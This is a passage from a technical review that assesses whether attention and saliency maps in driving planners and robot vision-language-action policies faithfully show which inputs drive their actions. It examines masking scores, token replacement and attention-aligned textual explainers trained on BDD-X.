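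They also left out methods that require gradients, because those are too slow to use while driving. They did not test weighting attention by the length of the vectors it multiplies either, although this needs no gradients and Kobayashi and colleagues had used it in language models. The results count against only the three scores tested, combined with one flagging rule. The differences among the three show that the choice of score matters, so a better one may exist, but it would still have to handle scenes in which nothing is relevant.

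### What object tests gain over pixel tests

Despite these limits, removing objects gives a much cleaner reference than Kim and Canny's masking of image regions. In PlanT 2.0, information about a vehicle enters only through its own token, so deleting the token removes all of that information without leaving a black patch. The reference also measures the change in the plan itself, not in its accuracy.

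However, the method cannot test anything missing from the list. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe repeated collisions with roadside fences, which PlanT 2.0 does not receive as input. The planner also gets exact positions from the simulator, whereas a camera-based planner has to find the objects first. It is an open question whether a camera-based planner's attention would do better or worse in a removal test.

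### Camera-based planners

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, studied three planners that each use six cameras. They avoided attention because they consider it not necessarily faithful. Instead, they divide the images into small regions and search for a set S that scores highly on

F(S) = −λ₁ ‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖ + λ₂ ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖

Here ŷ is the original trajectory, ŷ(S) is the trajectory when only S is visible, and ŷ(V∖S) is the trajectory when S is hidden. The λ₁ term favours regions that are sufficient to reproduce the plan, and the λ₂ term favours regions that are necessary for it. Including both helps when objects are redundant, since showing only one of the two red lights in the earlier example may still reproduce the braking. However, computing ŷ(S) requires showing the planner images with nearly everything hidden.

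Yang and colleagues then calculated three numbers that describe how concentrated each map is across the whole view, within each camera's image and between cameras. On recorded drives, these numbers together predicted whether the planned trajectory would hit something, with an AUROC of about 0.77. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collision case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Predictions based on the number and layout of visible objects reached only 0.55 to 0.64. The three numbers also correlated at about 0.30 with the distance between the planned trajectory and the human driver's.

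A map can usefully predict risk without being faithful, because it could track something else that makes a scene hard, such as poor visibility. Maps from RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, had lower faithfulness scores on all three planners but still scored 0.64 to 0.73 at predicting collisions. The more faithful maps predicted collisions better each time, though three planners are too few to establish a rule. The method is also too slow for use on the road, as one map took 3 to 21 minutes.

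In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) intervened inside the network instead. Their main example is GTRS, a planner that scores candidate trajectories separately for collisions, progress, obeying traffic lights and other criteria. They trained a sparse autoencoder, an added network that re-expresses the planner's internal vector using at most 64 of 256 units, some of which respond to recognisable things. Units that respond to a car ahead also influenced the predicted traffic-light score, probably because a close car ahead often means there is a junction or a light. A heat map that highlighted the car ahead would look sensible but would not reveal this shortcut.

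They then set to zero three units chosen for their influence on several of the scores. The planner's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without the autoencoder. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while the progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The driving depended on these units, but Motzkus and Bernhard report no comparison with zeroing three randomly chosen units, so the gain is weak evidence that they had correctly identified a fault. The gain also does not show that they repaired the traffic-light shortcut, since traffic-light compliance was already 0.999 and barely changed.

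Motzkus and Bernhard warn that heat maps for individual units can mislead, for example when a unit encodes lighting or weather. They got a clearer answer by removing a whole input. When they removed the rear camera from another planner, iPad, the units' activity did not change, which suggests that the planner does not use that camera.

Other researchers still present attention maps as evidence of good focus. In *Latent-WAM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a planner's image encoder to reproduce features from a network that reconstructs 3D scenes, which raised the driving score from 88.3 to 89.3 out of 100. Their maps show attention on lane markings and drivable areas with this training, and spread over the background without it. They conclude that the encoder without this training encodes noise that interferes with planning, but they compare the maps only by eye and report no test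 that masks the lanes or the background. The attention on the background could also come from attention sinks.

Wang and colleagues also write that attention shifts towards the intended direction of travel. But they describe the encoder that produces these maps as receiving only images, with the command to turn or go straight entering the network later. The shift must therefore come from something visible in the images, such as a turn the car has already begun. Changing the command while keeping the images the same would leave the attention map identical, even if the planned trajectory turned the other way.

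## Robot policies whose attention was compared with the effect of masking

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the jar", and outputs the motion of a robot arm. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of policies that make much the same motion when every image is fully masked, which suggests that these policies had memorised a motion for each task. The heat maps of such policies could still look normal, so Zhang and colleagues hid parts of the images, measured how the motion changed, and compared the resulting maps with attention maps.

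Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, in a simulator. It receives images from three cameras, one in front, one overhead and one on the robot's wrist. Each time it runs, it outputs 16 future steps, each with seven joint angles and a gripper command, and the robot carries out the first eight before the policy runs again. They fine-tuned it on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 tasks. It then succeeded in 59 per cent of trials on those tasks and 24 per cent of trials on 23 new ones.

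### The Interventional Significance Score

The Interventional Significance Score (ISS) adapts RISE, the random-masking method that Yang and colleagues used as a comparison for their driving maps. For a given moment, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the policy on the original images and record its action, a*.
2. Draw 100 random masks. Each is a 7 by 7 grid in which every cell stays visible with probability 0.3, enlarged to the size of the image.
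3. For each mask k, replace the hidden parts with a blurred copy of the image, run the policy again to get the action a_k, and compute the squared change δ_k = ‖a_k − a*‖².
4. For each region i, add up δ_k over all the masks that hid the region, and divide by 70, the number of masks expected to hide it.

As a formula, with N masks, keep probability p, and m_k,i equal to 1 if mask k leaves region i visible and 0 if it hides it:

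S_i = Σ_k δ_k (1 − m_k,i) / (N(1 − p))

The paper sometimes calls 0.3 the masking ratio, but in the formula it must be the share of the image that stays visible, so about 70 per cent is blurred in every run.

Hiding many regions at once helps detect regions the policy uses redundantly. In the earlier example of two red lights, masking either light alone changed nothing. Here, a mask that hides one light also hides the other 70 per cent of the time. If hiding both lights changes the action by 1, each light scores 0.7.

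A patch of sky in the same image scores 0.49, although it has no influence, because 49 per cent of the masks that hide the sky also hide both lights. The score is an average over masks that hide a region, and the formula does not subtract the effect of masks that leave the region visible. Zhang and colleagues point out that subtracting the overall average would not change the ranking of regions. But it would change any calculation that uses the size of the scores, including some of theirs.

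Chance also affects the ranking. The number of masks that hide a given cell typically varies between 65 and 75, but the formula always divides by 70. A cell can therefore score 7 per cent too high because more masks happened to hide it. This wouldn't conceal a strong influence, but it could rank a region with no influence above one with a weak influence.

The theory behind the score also differs from the procedure. Zhang and colleagues define the score as the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after replacing one token with an average token. They justify using the squared change by assuming that the policy outputs a normal distribution with a fixed spread σ, which makes the KL divergence equal to the squared distance between the two mean actions divided by 2σ². However, π0.5 generates its actions from random noise and can represent several ways of doing a task.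 If blurring the wall makes it grasp a cup from the left instead of the right, the squared change is large even if both grasps were about equally likely with and without the blur. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can fail in such cases. The calculation also needs the same starting noise in every run, because otherwise the action will change even without a mask. They treat the policy as deterministic but do not explain how they fixed the noise.

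One map takes 5.18 seconds to compute, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single run of the policy. In these tests the robot makes a new decision every 0.4 seconds, so it would make about 13 decisions in the time it takes to compute one map. The method still takes less computation than hiding the 768 image patches from the three cameras one at a time.

### The share that falls on the background

Zhang and colleagues use the score to check whether a policy relies on things it should ignore. They divide each image into the robot arm and gripper, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and everything else, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the top-scoring regions that fall in the third category. If 30 of the 100 highest-scoring pixels lie on the wall and the rest lie on the robot or task objects, the ratio is 0.3.

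The paper defines this ratio in more than one way. The main definition uses the regions that together hold the top k per cent of the total score, one appendix uses the highest-scoring pixels, and another uses the share of the *total* score that falls on the background. This last version would mostly measure the size of the background, because regions without influence still score well above zero. For example, a policy that depended on one cell and ignored a background filling half of the image would get a ratio of almost 0.5.

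For each of the 41 tasks and five random seeds, Zhang and colleagues compared the ratio with the success rate over 25 trials. With the cut-off at the top 10 per cent, the correlation was −0.77, so the ratio accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in success. They tried five cut-offs from 1 to 20 per cent and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. That choice probably inflates the figure only slightly, since they describe the correlations at the extreme cut-offs as slightly weaker.

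The 205 data points contain less information than 205 independent ones would, because on most tasks the success rate barely changed between seeds. The correlation also pools trained and new tasks. Based on the success rates in the paper, whether a task was in the training set would by itself have a correlation of about 0.49 with success. The ratio clearly correlates more strongly than that, but Zhang and colleagues do not report its correlation within each group.

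Object size is a more serious alternative explanation. One cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers about 2 per cent of an image, probably more than a jar lid does. When blurring that cell changes the action, the wall or floor around the lid gets a high score too. Tasks with small objects would then have high ratios even if the policy ignored the background, and small objects are also harder to grasp. One could check this by drawing an ideal map that highlights only the relevant objects, reducing it to the same 7 by 7 grid, and computing its ratio for each task. If this ratio also predicted success, we could infer little about the policy from the original result.

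Even without that problem, the correlation would not show that reliance on the background caused the failures. A policy that hasn't learned a task may react strongly to any change in the image. A better test would be to change the background while the robot works and see whether success rates fall more on tasks with high ratios. Zhang and colleagues also compare tasks for a single policy, so their results don't show whether the ratio could be used to predict which of two policies will generalise better.

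The ratio also depends on human judgement. The simulator outlines every object exactly, but Zhang and colleagues decided which categories count as irrelevant. Their introduction lists shadows among the nuisance cues, yet a gripper's shadow can show its height above the table. A policy that used this shadow would get a worse ratio even though the evidence is good. In this respect the NMR resembles a plausibility score, although the map it is computed from comes from interventions.

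### Comparing the score with attention

Zhang and colleagues compared ISS with two maps that need no masking. One shows how much attention each patch receives, and the other shows the length of each patch's vector. In 1,000 episodes, they altered only the regions they considered irrelevant, by adding texture, warping the image or blurring random patches. They then correlated the change in each map with the change in the policy's action. For ISS, the correlations under the three perturbations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72. For attention they were 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56, and for vector length 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40. (The paper lists the perturbations in two different orders, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which.)

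ISS has an advantage in this comparison because it is an average of changes in action. The patch perturbation also uses the same kind of grid, the same keep probability and the same blurred filler as ISS. This reuse probably made little extra difference, since ISS beats attention by 0.14 to 0.16 under all three perturbations. Attention was still informative, since its map tended to change more when the action changed more, even though computing the map involves no actions.

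The test does not directly measure faithfulness, because a map could change along with the action and still rank the regions wrongly. Replacing each map's top-ranked regions with a filler that neither method relies on would be a more direct test.

The attention in this comparison is also a poor representative of attention in robot policies. It comes from the last layer of the vision encoder, where image patches attend to each other before the network combines them with the instruction, so the map is the same whether the instruction is to close the jar or to open the drawer. The map also adds up all the attention each patch receives, so any attention sinks will stand out. Raw last-layer attention had already done worst in the tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, so its weaker result here is unsurprising.

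A second comparison is even less informative. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the irrelevant regions in 200 episodes and measured how similar each map remained, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same proportions. ISS scored 0.995, attention 0.959 and vector length 0.999. But ISS maps are similar almost by construction. Suppose one policy depends on a single cell of the 7 by 7 grid, and another on a different cell. In each map the relevant cell scores 1 and the other 48 cells score 0.7. The cosine similarity of the two maps is 0.996, even though the policies depend on different cells. The score of 0.995 is therefore no evidence of a stable explanation unless Zhang and colleagues first subtracted the shared background level, which they do not mention doing.

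The paper nevertheless ranks ISS above vector length in this test, because it also plots a change in action for each method. This change is 0.002 for ISS and attention, and 0.011 for vector length. The paper does not explain how the change can differ between methods. The same noise should change the policy's action by the same amount, whichever map one computes afterwards.

### Replacing tokens inside a world action model

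The attention most relevant to a robot's motion is the weight that the action-producing part of the network gives to each image region. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Foresight Actionable*, examined this attention in a *world action model*. In this type of policy, a video generator predicts how the scene will look next, and a second network, the action head, turns the generator's internal features into a motion. Qiu and colleagues had noticed that their humanoid robot could miss the object it was reaching for even when the predicted video was sensible.

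When researchers told a robot to put a banana in a box, the action head's attention fell largely on the robot's idle left hand and the table, instead of the place where the right hand met the banana. To find out which regions influenced the motion, they replaced the video generator's tokens one location at a time and measured how much the predicted action changed. In one scene, replacing tokens with their average value changed the action most where a person was standing in the background. Replacing tokens with zeros made the whole background affect the action.

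These pictures exaggerate how much the background drove the robot's motion, because Qiu and colleagues rescale each heat map so that its highest value is 1. Some region will therefore look bright even if no replacement changes the action much. As a more systematic measure, they divide the change in action from disturbing the region where hand and object meet by the change from disturbing a sample of background tokens. This ratio was 8.41 when they replaced the disturbed tokens with average values and 8.36 when they used tokens from outside the disturbed region, so the contact region mattered far more than the background sample.

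With zeros, however, the ratio was only 1.95, and with shuffled tokens it was 0.99. A token of zeros is probably unlike anything the action head received in training, so it may disturb the action wherever it appears. The shuffling result is harder to interpret, but it may mean that the action head mainly uses the tokens' contents and makes little use of their order within a region. Testing only with zeros would make this policy look much worse than testing only with averages.

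Qiu and colleagues then added a training penalty that pulls the video generator's features towards those of DINOv2, a pretrained image network that separates objects clearly. The penalty acts on features, unlike the penalties on robot attention covered in a later section. The robot's success rate on familiar objects rose from 34 to 80 per cent over 50 trials, and the action head's attention moved towards the region of contact. The sensitivity ratio with average values rose only from 8.41 to 10.31. Better features may well have improved the grasps in ways that neither the attention map nor the ratio captures. In simulation, the same kind of penalty raised success only from 58.4 to 61.8 per cent, and they found that many of the remaining failures came from objects slipping out of the hand.

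They compared two measures, attention and the effect of replacing each token, against regions that people had marked as where hand and object meet. They did not correlate the two measures with each other. Both came to match the marked regions better, but attention could still rank the individual tokens wrongly.

Qiu and colleagues also found that when they froze the video generator and trained only the action head, the head tended to rely on the robot's joint positions and ignore the images. Heat maps of such a policy's attention show how it reads images that have little effect on its actions.

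### Attention that overlaps the robot and the object

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, measured where the attention of π0.5 and an older policy, OpenVLA, falls during simulated tasks. They used the attention from action tokens to image patches, and took the outlines of the robot and the task's objects from the simulator. On long, two-step tasks, 63 per cent of π0.5's attention and 59 per cent of OpenVLA's fell on the robot or a relevant object. The most attended patch was on one of these 63 per cent of the time for π0.5 and 96 per cent for OpenVLA. When the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed.

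This is good evidence that the maps are plausible. But the calculation doesn't use the policy's output, so a policy that replayed a memorised motion could score just as well if its attention followed the moving arm. Interpreting the figures also requires knowing how much of the image the outlines cover. If the robot and objects fill half the image, uniform attention would put 50 per cent of its weight on them.

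The size of the outlines also affects another of Shi and colleagues' conclusions, that attention goes to the wider region where robot and object interact. They take the 10 per cent of patches with the most attention and divide the area these share with an outline by the total area that the two cover. For π0.5, the result is 0.14 for the objects alone and 0.22 for the robot and objects together. But randomly chosen patches would also score higher against a larger outline. If the objects cover 5 per cent of the image and the robot and objects together cover 30 per cent, the expected scores for random patches are about 0.03 and 0.08.

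Besides measuring overlap, Shi and colleagues blocked attention from action tokens to image tokens, which reduced π0.5's average success rate over four groups of tasks from 96.9 to 1.0 per cent. As a control, they blocked attention to the instruction, which reduced success by only 1.3 points, so blocking attention does not always make the policy fail. These results show that π0.5 needs direct access to the image when it produces an action, but they do not show which parts of the image it needs.

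In OpenVLA, by contrast, preventing the action tokens from attending to the image reduced success from 58.0 to 1.0 per cent on the long tasks, but only from 75.5 to 44.0 per cent on tasks that test spatial relations. Success dropped to zero when Shi and colleagues cut off the image earlier, while the network was reading the prompt, so some visual information evidently reaches the action through the text tokens. A heat map of attention from actions to the image leaves out this route, much as the attention map of Kim and Bansal's planner left out its second branch.

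Shi and colleagues tested individual regions by hiding them throughout a task and measuring how often the robot succeeded. They filled each region with the colour of its surroundings, with black, or with a coarse mosaic. The table shows how many percentage points π0.5's success rate fell on average, from 86.6 per cent without masking.

| Hidden region | Surrounding colour | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
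| Target object | 76.45 | 45.85 | 29.15 |
| Gripper | 52.90 | 6.70 | 12.45 |
| Whole robot | 56.25 | 14.45 | 18.60 |
| Robot without gripper | 6.95 | 4.85 | 2.50 |
| Background | – | 25.25 | 7.75 |

The target object matters most whatever the filler, which supports the attention maps in that respect. The effect of masking the gripper depends heavily on the filler. A black gripper keeps its outline, so its position is still visible, while a gripper painted in the surrounding colour practically disappears. The policy apparently needs the gripper's position but not the details of its appearance. The filler also changes the ranking of regions. With black, hiding the background hurts performance almost four times as much as hiding the gripper, but with a mosaic, hiding the gripper hurts it more.

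Overlap can mislead about which regions the policy uses. The overlap measure counts attention on the upper arm as well placed, although the policy hardly needs to see it: hiding the arm but not the gripper lowered performance by at most 7 points. The measure treats attention on the background as misplaced, yet blacking out the background lowered performance by 25 points. Some of that drop may have occurred because a black scene is strange to the policy, since using a mosaic instead caused a much smaller drop.

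Attention on the right object also does not show that the policy is following the instruction. When Shi and colleagues replaced "moka pot" with "frypan" in one instruction, the success rate fell from 75 to 30 per cent. If they scored the robot on the original task, as the comparison suggests, it still put the moka pot on the stove in almost a third of the trials. In those trials, a heat map centred on the pot would have looked like evidence of understanding to anyone who didn't know the instruction had changed.

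### Heat maps offered as proof of focus

*WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the kind of inference that these tests call into question. The paper trains a robot policy with the help of a model that has learned to tell successful attempts from failed ones. The policy's average success rate on a standard set of simulated tasks is 98.4 per cent, compared with 96.5 per cent without this training. The paper then shows the attention from action tokens to image patches in several scenes. Attention is strongest on the object that the robot is handling, and Liu and colleagues write that this "demonstrates" that the policy bases its decisions on the regions of contact and not on the background.

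The conclusion may be partly true, since a robot usually has to see an object to pick it up, and hiding the target was the most damaging change for π0.5. But the maps alone don't establish it, and Liu and colleagues present no masking result with them. The higher success rate doesn't establish it either, because a policy can improve by using the background more effectively.

The evidence is weaker still because the maps colour only the patches that hold the top 3 to 10 per cent of the attention, leaving at least 90 per cent of it invisible. A policy that spread most of its attention thinly over many background patches could produce the same map.

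## A driving controller and a text explainer trained to attend to the same regions

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, used a controller's attention map as a training target for a second network, rather than examining the map after training as in the earlier cases. The second network explains the driving in sentences such as "because the light is red", and an alignment penalty pulls its attention towards the controller's. With the penalty, the sentences resembled human explanations slightly more, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether the sentences gave the controller's actual reasons.

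Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. A *rationalisation* justifies an action after the fact, while an *introspective explanation* draws on the internal state of the system that acted. A passenger who sees a car stop at a red light can rationalise the stop without knowing anything about the controller. Kim and colleagues say that introspective explanations represent causal relationships between the system's input and its behaviour, and they treat the explaining network's sentences as introspective if it attends to the same regions as the controller.

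### Explanations written by onlookers

To train the second network, Kim and colleagues built the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset, or BDD-X. It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, about 40 seconds each and over 77 hours in total, with the car's recorded speed, course and position. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined that they were driving instructors. They marked the start and end of each action and wrote what the driver did and why, in separate boxes. For example, one worker wrote that the car was changing to the left lane because a school bus ahead was stopping. The dataset has over 26,000 pairs of descriptions and reasons.

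The workers did not know what the driver was thinking or anything about a controller. Kim and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the reference explanations are themselves rationalisations, and add that no human can give a true account of what a controller computed.

Two workers each annotated 998 of the videos, which shows roughly how much onlookers agree. Kim and colleagues compared their texts using CIDEr, a score that counts shared words and short phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. Where the marked time intervals overlapped by more than half, the explanations scored 97.49, compared with 28.39 for random pairs. In 165 clips, the two workers described the action in identical words, and their explanations of it scored 200.72. Explanations taken from a different video with the same description scored 136.72. Someone who knew what the car did but had not seen the road could therefore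 get 68 per cent of a second onlooker's score.

### One shared map or two similar maps

The controller takes the four latest video frames, sampled ten times a second. Its convolutional layers produce a grid of 12 by 20 regions with 64 numbers each. It then applies soft attention and an LSTM, as in Kim and Canny's steering network, except that this controller adds the weighted vectors together. It also receives navigational information and measurements of the car's motion, such as its speed. It predicts the car's acceleration and change of course.

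The second network, the explainer, is another LSTM that writes the description and the explanation word by word as one sequence. It weights the clip's frames separately for each word, so different words can draw on different frames. Every version of the explainer also receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course.

In *strong alignment*, the explainer has no spatial attention of its own. It reads the context vectors that the controller has already computed, so the two networks share one map. In *weak alignment*, the explainer computes its own map over the controller's image features, and its training loss includes the penalty

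λ_a Σ_t KL(α_controller ‖ α_explainer)

where t runs over frames and the coefficient λ_a sets the weight of the penalty. For two maps p and q, the KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

With λ_a = 0, the explainer can attend anywhere. Kim and colleagues call this unaligned version the rationalisation model, although it still receives the controller's features and predictions and lacks only the controller's attention map.

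Suppose the controller gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the pedestrian, the van and the gap from the earlier braking example, and the explainer gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.88 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.63

With λ_a = 10, this frame adds 6.3 to the loss.

The controller's weight multiplies each term, so the penalty mainly penalizes an explainer for neglecting regions the controller attends to. A map that is too broad is therefore penalized less than one that is too narrow. An explainer that spreads its attention evenly over the three regions has a divergence of 0.30. One that puts 0.98 on the pedestrian and 0.01 on each of the others has a divergence of 0.59, almost as high as the one that confused the pedestrian with the van, even though it and the controller both give the pedestrian the most weight.

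### A separate penalty for a sparse map

Another penalty acts on the controller alone. For each frame, Kim and colleagues add λ_c H(α) to the controller's loss, where

H(α) = −Σ_i α_i ln α_i

is the entropy of its attention map. The entropy of the map with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 is 0.80, and that of a map with weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 is 0.11. Raising λ_c therefore makes the map sparser, whereas Kim and Canny had intended their 2017 penalty to spread attention out.

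The two penalties interact because a sparser target is harder to match by chance. An explainer that spreads its attention evenly has a divergence of 0.30 from the first of these two maps but 0.99 from the second, which is sparser.

The table shows the effects of both coefficients. The control errors are average absolute differences from what the human driver did. The explanation scores are CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr. The weakly aligned explainers used λ_a = 10. A dash marks a combination that Kim and colleagues do not report.

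| λ_c | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Course error (degrees) | Explanation score, unaligned | Explanation score, strong alignment | Explanation score, weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06 | 61.99 | 62.24 | 64.19 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10 | – | 63.36 | 68.56 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17 | – | 66.09 | 69.52 |
| 1000 | 5.02 | 6.94 | – | – | – |

Acceleration error rises by 2 per cent at λ_c = 10 and 17 per cent at 100, and more than doubles at 1000. Kim and colleagues describe the harm to control as slight, which is fair for the first two settings. They didn't test the explanations at 1000, so we can't tell whether these would have kept improving while the driving got much worse.

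The relative sizes of the terms in the loss probably explain this pattern. A map over 240 regions has an entropy of at most ln 240, or about 5.5, so concentrating attention on one region lowers the loss by at most about 55 per frame at λ_c = 10, 550 at 100 and 5,500 at 1000. The means and standard deviations in the paper imply squared control errors of about 270 per frame at λ_c = 0, if training used the same units. The entropy term is therefore small relative to the control error at λ_c = 10 but can be many times larger at 1000.

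### How much of the gain came from alignment

Explanation scores increase from top to bottom in both aligned columns, and Kim and colleagues conclude that sparser maps improve the explanations. But only the first row compares aligned and unaligned explainers at the same λ_c, and in that row strong alignment adds 0.25 points and weak alignment adds 2.20.

The best weakly aligned explainer scores 7.53 points higher than the unaligned one, but it also takes its inputs from a different controller. Changing λ_c changes the image features and predicted controls that every explainer receives, whether or not it is aligned. The controls predicted at λ_c = 100 were slightly less accurate, so the gain is unlikely to come from better controls, but it could come from better image features. Running an unaligned explainer on the controller with λ_c = 100 would have separated the effect of alignment from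 the effect of changing the controller.

The scores for descriptions ("the car stops") suggest that the choice of controller itself affects the results. They fell at λ_c = 10 under both kinds of alignment, from 213.6 to 203.6 for strong and from 219.7 to 206.6 for weak, then recovered at 100. Both explainers probably used the same controller, so some quirk of that controller may have lowered both scores by about 5 per cent. Weak alignment's gain in explanation score at λ_c = 0 was smaller, at 3.5 per cent. Kim and colleagues give one score per setting, without repeated training runs, so this gain may be due to chance.

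Kim and colleagues tried only 0 and 10 for λ_a, which shows very little about the coefficient's effect. Ten may also be a very high value. The average action in BDD-X lasts about 11 seconds, or roughly 100 frames. If the penalty sums the divergence over all of them, a divergence of 0.3 per frame adds 300 to the loss when λ_a is 10. *X-Blocks* (2026) gives the average length of the dataset's sentences as 13.8 words, counting description and explanation together. Even if an explainer picked each word at random from a vocabulary of 2,000, the wording part of the loss would be only about 105. On these figures, training would have made the two maps nearly identical before it improved the wording much. Kim and colleagues show example maps but don't report the divergence that remained after training. Testing λ_a at values such as 0.1 and 1 would have shown whether a looser match gives better or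 worse sentences.

λ_a could not affect the driving, because Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and froze it before training the explainer, although they print a single loss that sums all the terms, which suggests joint training. Freezing the controller is convenient for an engineer who wants to add sentences to a finished one. But it also means that the unchanged driving is not evidence that alignment is harmless in general, because a penalty that also adjusted the controller's attention might make it drive better or worse. Of the two coefficients, only λ_c could have changed both the explanations and the control performance, and Kim and colleagues measured both with λ_c set to 0, 10 and 100.

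### Five clips out of 250

Kim and colleagues also had people rate the explanations for 250 randomly chosen clips. Three judges rated each explanation, and it counted as correct if at least two of them said it was. By this standard, 160 of the unaligned explanations (64.0 per cent) were correct, compared with 156 of the strongly aligned ones (62.4 per cent) and 165 of the weakly aligned ones (66.0 per cent).

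The weakly aligned model thus led the unaligned model by five clips. If the verdicts on the two models had differed only on those five clips, a five-to-nil split in either direction would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The verdicts almost certainly differed on more clips, which makes the five-clip lead even weaker evidence. The aligned models in this test also used the controller with λ_c = 100, while the unaligned model used the one with λ_c = 0.

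The judges rated the strongly aligned explainer lowest, although it is tied most closely to the controller. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller attends to places where a stop sign *could* be, and that these regions confuse the explainer. If so, the strongly aligned explainer scored lower because it used the controller's real attention map, including the spurious regions. The weakly aligned explainer can depart from that map where doing so helps it match the human texts, so it may have scored better because it was less faithful to the controller's attention.

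### Whose reasons the sentences give

Both the scores and the judges' ratings depend on how well a sentence matches the events in a video of a person driving. The controller never moved the car. Suppose the driver stops at a red light, but the controller predicts acceleration because the car ahead is pulling away. A faithful explanation of that prediction would mention the car ahead, but it would score badly because the reference text mentions the light. A sentence about the light would score well even if the controller had ignored the light.

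The evaluation therefore measures plausibility. Kim and colleagues largely accept this, and say that alignment improves plausibility "from a human perspective". Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, warn that a separate explainer may learn to produce whatever explanations its users prefer. They imagine a faulty car that stops whenever it rains and an explainer that attributes the stops to red lights. Training on BDD-X could lead an explainer to make the same error without any feedback from users, because onlookers often give traffic lights as the reason for a stop. The word "light" occurs 6,116 times in the dataset's roughly 26,000 explanations.

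An explainer can also score well from the action alone, much as the borrowed explanations did. If the controller predicts braking, "because the light is red" is a good guess whatever the image shows. Three captioning networks that did not receive the predicted controls scored between 51 and 53, about 9 points below the unaligned explainer. The networks differ in other ways, but this gap is larger than any Kim and colleagues attribute to alignment. They report no test of an explainer given the controls and a blank image, which would show how much the image contributed to the sentences.

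Better grammar also raises these scores. Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023), in *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, rebuilt the strongly aligned design and trained it on the 70 per cent of BDD-X that they could still obtain. None of the sentences they inspected was completely correct. They then trained the explainer to predict each word's part of speech, and penalised missing or repeated markers for the start, middle and end of a sentence. These changes raised the explanations' score on METEOR, another measure of word overlap, from 10.47 to 15.95. In the 2018 study, no aligned model had improved on the unaligned model's METEOR score of 12.04 by more than 0.3. The implementations differ, so the comparison is rough, but correcting the form of the sentences, which has nothing to do with the controller's reasons, produced a much larger gain than alignment did.

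In *ADAPT*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one network to write sentences and predict controls from shared video features, without aligning any attention maps. Its explanations reached a CIDEr score of 102.6 on BDD-X. Without the control task, the score fell to 89.7, so learning to predict controls improved the explanations. But the text and control parts can run independently after training, and neither uses the other's output, so the network could correctly explain why the human driver stopped while predicting that the car should accelerate.

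### The controller's map as the standard

Even if the explainer's map matched the controller's perfectly and its words described what it attends to, its explanations would be only as faithful as the controller's map. In the braking example, the controller gave the pedestrian 70 per cent of the attention, but the van accounted for most of the braking. An explainer with a penalty of zero would also attend mainly to the pedestrian. If it wrote "because a pedestrian is at the kerb", the sentence would match the map but give the wrong cause.

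Kim and Canny's causal filtering had already discarded 62 and 58 per cent of the attended blobs on two datasets. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that unfiltered regions may have no causal effect, but they aligned the explainer with the unfiltered map and left filtering to future work. The obvious next experiment is to remove the spurious regions from the controller's map, rescale the rest and use the result as the target. If the strongly aligned explainer did poorly because its target included places where a sign could be, its sentences should then improve.

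They also claim that regions outside the attended area cannot affect the output. This is too strong, because the LSTM's starting memory comes from an unweighted average of all the regions, as in Xu and colleagues' caption network.

The car's own motion may matter more. Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, so a controller that receives the speed at each moment and has a memory can estimate the latest acceleration without looking at the road. The errors are consistent with this. A network with the motion and navigation inputs but no LSTM or attention had an acceleration error of 6.09. One with an LSTM and attention but without those inputs, and with one frame instead of four, had an error of 6.87. Combining everything reduced the error to 2.29. The comparison lacks a network with the LSTM and the extra inputs but no attention, which would show whether attention contributed to that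 improvement. If the controller gets its acceleration mainly from recent speeds, an explanation that cites a red light gives the wrong reason, even if the attention maps agree closely.

Agreement between maps also shows only that the networks attend to the same regions. Each region has 64 numbers, and the controller might use the ones that respond to lane markings while the explainer uses the ones that respond to a car in the same region. Strong alignment does not prevent this, because the two networks process the shared context vector through different layers.

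*Faithful Attention Explainer* (2024), which explains image classifiers, similarly argues that word-overlap scores give no insight into faithfulness. It checks whether the sentence names the object part closest to the peak of a GradCAM map. For a controller, this check would at least connect the words to a region, but it would still use a saliency map as the standard, so it would need support from a removal test.

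### Changing the words or the scene

Some of the same researchers later reversed the order of the two networks. In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) trained a model on BDD-X that first writes an observation, such as "the light is red", then turns it into a command, such as "the car is stopped". The model uses the command as an input when it predicts the car's path. In a simulator, it failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at a stop marking. It failed less often when the researchers supplied the sentence "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign".

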